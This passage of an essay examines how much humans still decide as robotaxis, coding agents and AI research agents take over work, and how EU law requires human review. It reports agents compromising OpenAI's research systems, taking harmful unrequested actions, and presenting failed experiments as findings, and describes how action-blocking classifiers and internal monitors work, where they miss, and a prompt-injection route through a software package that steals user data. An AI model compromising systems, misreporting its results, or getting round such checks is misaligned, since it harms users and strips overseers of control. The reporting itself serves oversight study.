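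Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) sent seven companies questions about remote help, and argues that it needs much stricter standards in a car with nobody at the wheel than in one with a human backup. Markey has since asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

### Two million assisted cars and four thousand robotaxis

Cars that depend on a driver still vastly outnumber those that don't. Waymo has a little over 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The 2 million Teslas in the 2023 recall outnumber them by about 500 to one, and other carmakers sell similar systems. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, whereas Uber provides more than a million trips an hour, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. The gap is wider in miles driven. Waymo added about 50 million miles between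 March and June 2026, a rate of 200 million a year, while Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, or 15,000 for each of Waymo's.

A taxi firm that gives its drivers Level 2 assistance still pays all of them, so it saves almost nothing on labour until it can remove them. A private owner pays no driver, and buys assistance because it makes the journey less tiring. This helps to explain why assistance spread among private cars while the companies that removed the driver mostly run taxis. Many owners would presumably also like to sleep or work on the way, but Level 2 does not allow it, and cars that would allow it are not widely on sale.

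Waymo gave 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and ten times as many less than two years later. If its mileage kept growing at that rate, it would match all American driving in about eight years, though few businesses grow tenfold four times in a row. Waymo already faces some of that difficulty in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed a record 1.5 million rides in the state in September 2026 after a sluggish summer, but that its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

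## Coding agents: how much people hand over and what their approval adds

A programmer supervising a coding agent has an easier job than someone supervising a car. The agent can stop before each step and wait for an answer, and the programmer can undo most of its mistakes. Agents have also spread further in programming than in other office work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface were for software engineering. Anthropic can see what users approve, refuse and interrupt, so it has unusually direct evidence of how much they hand over. But it also sells the agent, and Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary.

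### Augmented and automated conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports, begun in February 2025, on how people use Claude. A Claude model sorts a sample of conversations into five types, which the reports combine into two groups:

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
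| Task iteration | Works on the task with Claude over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to comment on the user's own work | Augmentation |

"Augmentation" has a looser meaning here than it did for Engelbart. It includes asking for advice and copying it without thinking, while someone who corrects a draft five times may count as automating.

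On Claude.ai, the company's chat service, automated use overtook augmented use in the data for August 2025 and then fell back. The figures come from Anthropic (2026), and those for August follow from the changes it reports:

| Month of the data | Augmented | Automated | Directive type alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

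The remaining conversations fitted neither group. The first report had divided all use into 57 per cent augmentation and 43 per cent automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic (2026) reported that the augmented share rose slightly again in February 2026.

Anthropic suggests that new features, such as a memory that lasts between conversations, drew people back to collaborating with Claude in the autumn of 2025. It also sorted the November conversations with a newer model than the August ones. It says such a change usually has a modest effect, but the swing was only about five points, so even a modest effect could matter. The data therefore show no clear shift towards either automation or collaboration since the summer of 2025, though the automated share was still higher in November than in January.

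Many businesses use Claude through the API, which lets their own software send requests, often with no person present. In November 2025, about three quarters of these requests counted as automation. That share fell sharply in February 2026, but by then a large part of the traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits each job into many small requests. The drop may therefore reflect a change in the sample more than a change in how businesses work.

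The share of conversations classed as automation or augmentation is also a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Anthropic's own example of automation is the request "Translate this paragraph into French", which leaves Claude very little to decide. Here the label overstates Claude's role, but counting conversations can overstate people's role by much more. Suppose that people make four of the five decisions in each of nine augmented chats, while an agent makes 199 of the 200 decisions in one delegated job. Nine in ten conversations are augmented, but people make only 37 of the 245 decisions, or 15 per cent.

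Anthropic found that coding, the work people delegate most, was moving from Claude.ai to more automated use through the API, so the chat figures could stay near half and half while delegation grew elsewhere. In a later Index report, Anthropic rated Claude's freedom to decide on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings were higher in Claude Code than in the chat products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. About two thirds of the average gap in ratings came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and a gap remained when both products ran the same model. How much people delegate seems to depend partly on product design, which the maker controls.

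### What to build and how to build it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts the decisions made by users and by Claude in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

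The user's overall share depends on how many decisions of each kind a job contains. In a job with 10 planning and 40 execution decisions, the user would make 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions, or 30 per cent of the total. But planning is most of what Engelbart meant by executive capability, and the user still makes most of the planning decisions. Engelbart's architect has a larger share than the user does, since Claude already makes three planning decisions in ten.

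Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It took about eight when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of both the planning and execution decisions.

Users who understood their problem got more from the agent. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15 per cent of sessions ended in what Anthropic calls verified success, meaning that the model classified the session as successful and found hard evidence such as passing tests. The figure was 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or above. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else.

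The model's ratings of expertise and success are not independent, because it based both on the same transcript. It judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks and values, which removes some other explanations but not this one. The 70 per cent is also an average only for sessions with a person present. The study leaves out runs without one, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

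Claude's success rates also suggest that people's corrections matter. In the November 2025 data, its success rate on API requests fell from about 60 per cent for tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45 per cent for those over five hours. The rate fell to 50 per cent for tasks of about 3.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. On Claude.ai, where users can correct Claude as they go, Anthropic estimated that the rate would not fall to 50 per cent until tasks reached about 19 hours. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of having a person there, because people bring different tasks to the two services and the API sample contains single exchanges, some of them from the middle of a longer job.

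### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Unless the user switched the requests off, Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, which put a human in the loop for almost every action. The autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of them, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

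They moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that they were still watching. That is plausible, but part of the increase comes simply from no longer approving each step, since people who do can stop the agent by refusing and rarely need to interrupt it. The reasons also had little to do with danger. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). The study did not measure how often people failed to interrupt when they should have.

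Claude also paused to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. Gwern's proof depends on an agent pausing at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be doing so.

The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but a small group was giving the agent much longer jobs. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat as the number of users doubled.

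Anthropic compares these times with the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

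The comparison supports that conclusion less than it seems to. METR's five hours measure how difficult a task is for a person, while the 45 minutes measure how long Claude ran, and an agent may finish a five-hour task in half an hour. METR's tests also have no real consequences, and a model at its 50 per cent horizon fails half the tasks, which few employers would accept without a check. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers are not directly comparable. It has better evidence in the longest turns, which grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out. This suggests that users' habits were holding the agent back at least as much as its ability. Inside the company, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

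The study also examined nearly a million tool calls made through the API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. Only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions. Claude made these judgements from the requests alone and could not see whether a customer's staff checked the work afterwards.

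People were involved in 87 per cent of the tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This is the reverse of medicine, where machines took over the routine decisions first. One reason is that a complex task has too many steps for anyone to approve each one. A simple task can also have higher stakes than a complex one. For example, a one-line change to a bank's payment system can do far more damage than a compiler someone writes for fun.

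### An automated check replaces the prompts

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking most individual users and small teams to approve each action. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier now sorts every tool call into safe or unsafe, checking for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return. Users can still choose another mode. In October the company said it would extend the new default to most of its other Claude apps.

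Anthropic's main argument was that approval had become a habit. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all the commands were safe. The users' settings are stronger evidence. Almost half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

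The same people rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, and were 13 times as likely to reject a plan as a single command. Users may read a plan more carefully than the hundredth command they are asked to approve, because a plan is shorter than the work it describes and covers decisions they mostly make themselves.

To find out whether users would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per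 cent).

Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This comparison shows what a person adds to a machine that is already checking, which the evidence from chess and much of medicine did not. A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. The 5 per cent figure rests on six caught commands, but it does not support the hope that people notice the dangers a machine overlooks.

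Fatigue explains only part of the poor result. Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. That fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, so asking for approval less often should help.

The trial's weaknesses do not all favour the company. The testers were not protecting their own code, and programmers whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. More seriously, the announcement does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the trial. That figure matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions had at least one block, but nobody has published how many of those blocks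 were mistakes.

Anthropic also had reasons to hope for this result. Its *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, which makes the product more useful to customers who want to leave it running. The company reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive.

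Evidence from real use agrees with the trial but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the two modes may trigger flags for different reasons, so these percentages do not measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

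### Attacks hidden in what the agent reads

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that its check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read.

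Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and it tried 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded in 5.83 per cent of attempts against an OpenAI model with a similar automatic reviewer, though OpenAI changed that reviewer soon afterwards. Without any safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models still succeeded in only 0.09 per cent of attempts, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection in this test.

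A result of zero in 720 would rule out a true rate much above 0.4 per cent if every attempt were independent, but ten attempts at the same attack are not, and a real attacker can keep inventing new ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, separately wrote attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The classifier missed 12 per cent at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

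Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A software package includes instructions for the agent to download some model files before it runs the tests, and the program that downloads them steals the user's data. The command looks routine, and a person would probably approve it too. He prefers to keep agents away from any data or tools an attacker could use to do harm, a defence that does not depend on a person or a machine recognising a bad command. It resembles the limits regulators placed on automated trading after Knight's collapse.

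Anthropic still recommends that people review any of Claude's actions that could affect important systems customers already use. Users who follow that advice will read fewer but more consequential commands. The old default could not achieve this because users got the same prompt for harmless commands as for ruinous ones.

### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic used to be short of people who could write code, and is now short of people who can pay attention to it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. An employee who only supervised could spend ten minutes on each hour of agent work, or about three minutes in the research teams, where the ratio was 19 to one. That is still more than the 84 seconds an hour that a Waymo assistant has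 for each car, but employees have other work to do. Even outside the technical teams, employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Wilmers and colleagues found that employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents. This moves employees further from the work, because they then see what the tools select. It may still be the best use of their time, since the auto mode trial suggests that reading every command achieves very little.

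The pressure to reduce people's role further is strong. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Claude spends about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Removing all of that waiting would let a session finish in a fifth of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because the person spends some of that time deciding what to do next, and because an employee with several sessions can work on one while another waits.

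Output rose a lot by the company's measures. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that commits (saved changes to code) per engineer increased 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not during the same period, and found that the amount of code rose sharply after adoption. The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so some of the difference may come from who they were and what they were working on.

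Commits also measure an early stage of the work. They rise when people build more software, but also when an agent saves its changes in smaller pieces or writes code that somebody later throws away. The data in Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions don't show whether anyone used the code afterwards. In other jobs at Anthropic, where the work ends with something another person has to accept or pay for, the gains were smaller. Deals closed per salesperson rose by a factor of 1.7, and hires per recruiter by 1.4. These are different jobs, and the company's growth affects both figures, but they give some reason to doubt that 5.1 times as many commits means 5.1 times as much useful software. If engineers spent the same total time on review as before, each commit would get about a fifth as much review time.

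Anthropic's hiring also fits the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that too few people will have the experience to check AI's work. The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent by mid-2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. Managers increasingly look for judgment and the ability to work independently. A fast-growing company that can hire experienced staff from its rivals may never feel the shortage, but the industry as a whole has no outside source of senior engineers.

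Engineers had already raised a similar worry in an August 2025 survey, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). The 132 respondents said they could fully delegate at most 20 per cent of their work, and many feared losing the skill of writing and criticising code. Claude users were more positive in the 2026 Index survey, where 68 per cent said they learned more with AI. Those who delegated most reported this about as often as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill.

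## AI research: who decides how the next models are built

The companies that sell coding agents also use them to build their next models. Far fewer people build AI models than drive or practise medicine, but their decisions affect every field that uses the models. Researchers choose what data a model learns from, which behaviour training rewards and which tests the model has to pass before release. If they leave those choices to an AI system and it chooses badly, the same fault can appear in a chatbot for patients, a coding agent and the model that helps build the next one. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement.

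*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of what models can do are a poor guide to how far AI research has been automated. Such tests may not reflect how much work companies have automated, whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, or whether people can still oversee the work. Most of the more direct evidence comes from the companies themselves, which decide what to publish.

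### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which it built from internal work records such as Slack messages. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty tasks that go into building a model and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI had automated it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of the levels:

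| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | over 64% |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything from finding the problem to deploying the solution, with no person involved | none |

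The shares for AL3 and below follow from Anthropic's statement that AI collaborates or leads in over 90 per cent of the work.

At AL4 a person still sets the task. A researcher who asks Claude to find out why a training run crashed delegates most of the job but still decides what to train. The 26 per cent therefore measures how much work people delegate and gives little information about who directs the research. No outside group appears to have checked the figure.

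About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, far too many for people to watch. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those, or roughly one in 2,000, reach a person. Researchers also supervise the agents they start themselves, but these figures don't measure how closely.

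Anthropic also published figures on whether automation favours capabilities over safety. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI, the safety share was 12 per cent. The company counted work that helped both equally as capability work, so the true shares may be higher. By this measure, automated research did not favour capabilities more than human research did. But the figures cover a single week, and Globaia notes that Anthropic dropped a planned outside check of how it divides its computing power before the evaluators reached any conclusions.

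### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had announced the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. Attendance had fallen at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues fix their experiments, and one team had stopped holding them.

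The intern still gets a lot of human help. Over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without intervention, but OpenAI says that its agents need significant steering, especially on complex work. This fits OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction, but the word "automated" somewhat overstates the system's independence.

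The success rates behind the claim come from an AI classifier, which OpenAI used to judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI included only tasks for which it could establish the true outcome, so the rates leave out much of the work in which researchers don't yet know what a good answer looks like.

### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research without human guidance. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

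An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. It could use the web, but nobody had published an answer for it to find. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The team stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The result fits other evidence on technical work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's findings from its code and data. AI systems went from about 20 per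 cent success on it in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were similar to the authors' own, but the agents were bad at judging what their experiments showed. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak experiments, and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that a few unsuccessful signals could not show that no useful signal existed. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

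More criticism would not have helped much. A reviewing agent rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents writing the papers treated them all as about equally important. Those agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, as they needed to. The study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good paper, because the reviewer never saw one.

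Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work and had already answered the same question in their own way. The team also included Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued that AI spreads slowly, so its members had views at stake, as the companies do. But a repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, produced nearly all the same faults. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, and the team plans to test some of them.

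### Who chooses the question

Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents the questions, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can find a question worth asking. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the six phases on Epoch AI's list: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in all six grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This is limited evidence of who does the planning, because the share would be small even if agents did most of it. OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision takes very few. An instruction to drop one approach and scale up another fits in a sentence, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines.

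Anthropic has compared people and models more directly, by assessing which picked the better next step in research sessions. Its best model beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to gentic.news. At the later rate, a researcher who always followed the model would usually choose better than one who ignored it, but a researcher who could recognise the other 36 per cent of cases would still add a good deal.

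However, choosing a next step is a smaller decision than choosing a research question. Anthropic still considered people better at judging which problems matter and when an approach has reached a dead end. The agents that wrote the rejected papers were poor at noticing dead ends.

### Whether progress has doubled

If agents carry out much of the work, models should be improving faster. METR, which developed the time horizon measure, spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic, using results from unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

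The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given lower estimates of the speed-up, at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model) and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, so the case for a doubling depends partly on systems that outsiders cannot test.

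METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant to researchers, but the evaluators saw signs "that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

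In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes half as long, and the unchanged part takes up 91 per cent of that time. That part would include waiting for experiments to run and the time people spend reading and deciding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June.

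Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that this implies a researcher's output more than doubled, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. That condition would not hold if agents write longer code for the same job.

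METR's study is the best outside evidence on the pace of progress at any of these companies, but Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that its benchmark index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens, and its researchers disagreed about some of the findings.

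The doubling and the two rejected papers are compatible, because an agent that writes bad papers alone can still make a researcher much faster by finishing the well-specified jobs she gives it. Kirgis and colleagues leave open how much of the progress in leading models requires open-ended research and how much comes from raising scores on known measures. If most of it comes from raising scores, agents could take over most of the work that improves models before they can judge a research question well.

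### How people took decisions back

People can still stop the process, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened and tested its controls. On 7 August, it further restricted work on its Astra model after seeing early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

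In the week after the second restriction, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI infers that researchers found other uses for the machines. Limiting one model can make that model safer to work on, but it will barely slow research unless the company also limits total computing power.

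By September, some leaders of AI companies were asking for a wider slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar appeal on 12 September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not. Trump also rejected the idea of new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

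Anthropic had explained in June that it would not stop by itself because, it argued, another company would take the lead. It proposed a way for laboratories in several countries to slow down together and verify that the others had done so. The companies that make the agents, too, face the economic pressure that Gwern described. Yet Anthropic was working about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive called for restraint.

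Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of employees. There is a good case for outside review. In May, METR (2026) judged that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research would accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Six months later METR reported such an acceleration. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

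Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He also promised a company report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy. The plan for outside evaluators, as Ghaffary describes it, gives them access to information but less power than a human on the loop has. The company would still decide whether to stop a training run.

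## Laws and policies that require a person to decide

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decide for themselves which steps of their research need a person's approval. Banks, employers and armies have less freedom, because laws and military policies give people a role in some of their decisions. Such rules could counter the economic pressure that Quiter and Gwern describe, since a firm can't legally cut a reviewer it must have. But most of these rules require less than a human in the loop, and a legally required reviewer may not improve the decision.

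### When a credit score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

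Under the article's three exceptions, a firm may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In those cases the machine can decide first, and a human gets involved only if the person asks.

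The word "solely" seems to let a firm avoid the rule by having a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

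The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give her one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA could still rely on an exception if national law provided a valid one, which the German court had to determine.

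SCHUFA's software is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it only produces a number. The Court looked at what people do with the number, which is a better guide to who decides. But how often people follow the number is not enough to show who decides. Suppose two loan officers each accept 97 of 100 scores. One reads every file and rejects the three scores that are wrong, while the other rejects three at random. They accept scores equally often, but only the first is exercising judgment, and an inspector would have to read the three rejected cases to tell them apart.

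### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act regulates both the design and the use of AI systems. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, *Article 14* requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

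Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect, so a competent person on the loop could be enough to comply.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them wrongly accepts one false match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in 25. The second check adds much less if both misread the same blurred photograph. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, although a false match there can lead to someone being detained.

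These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone systems had been due to start on 2 August 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

The European Commission has also proposed to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seemed to agree, since a draft of their compromise text left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

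### Britain loosens its rule and California adds one

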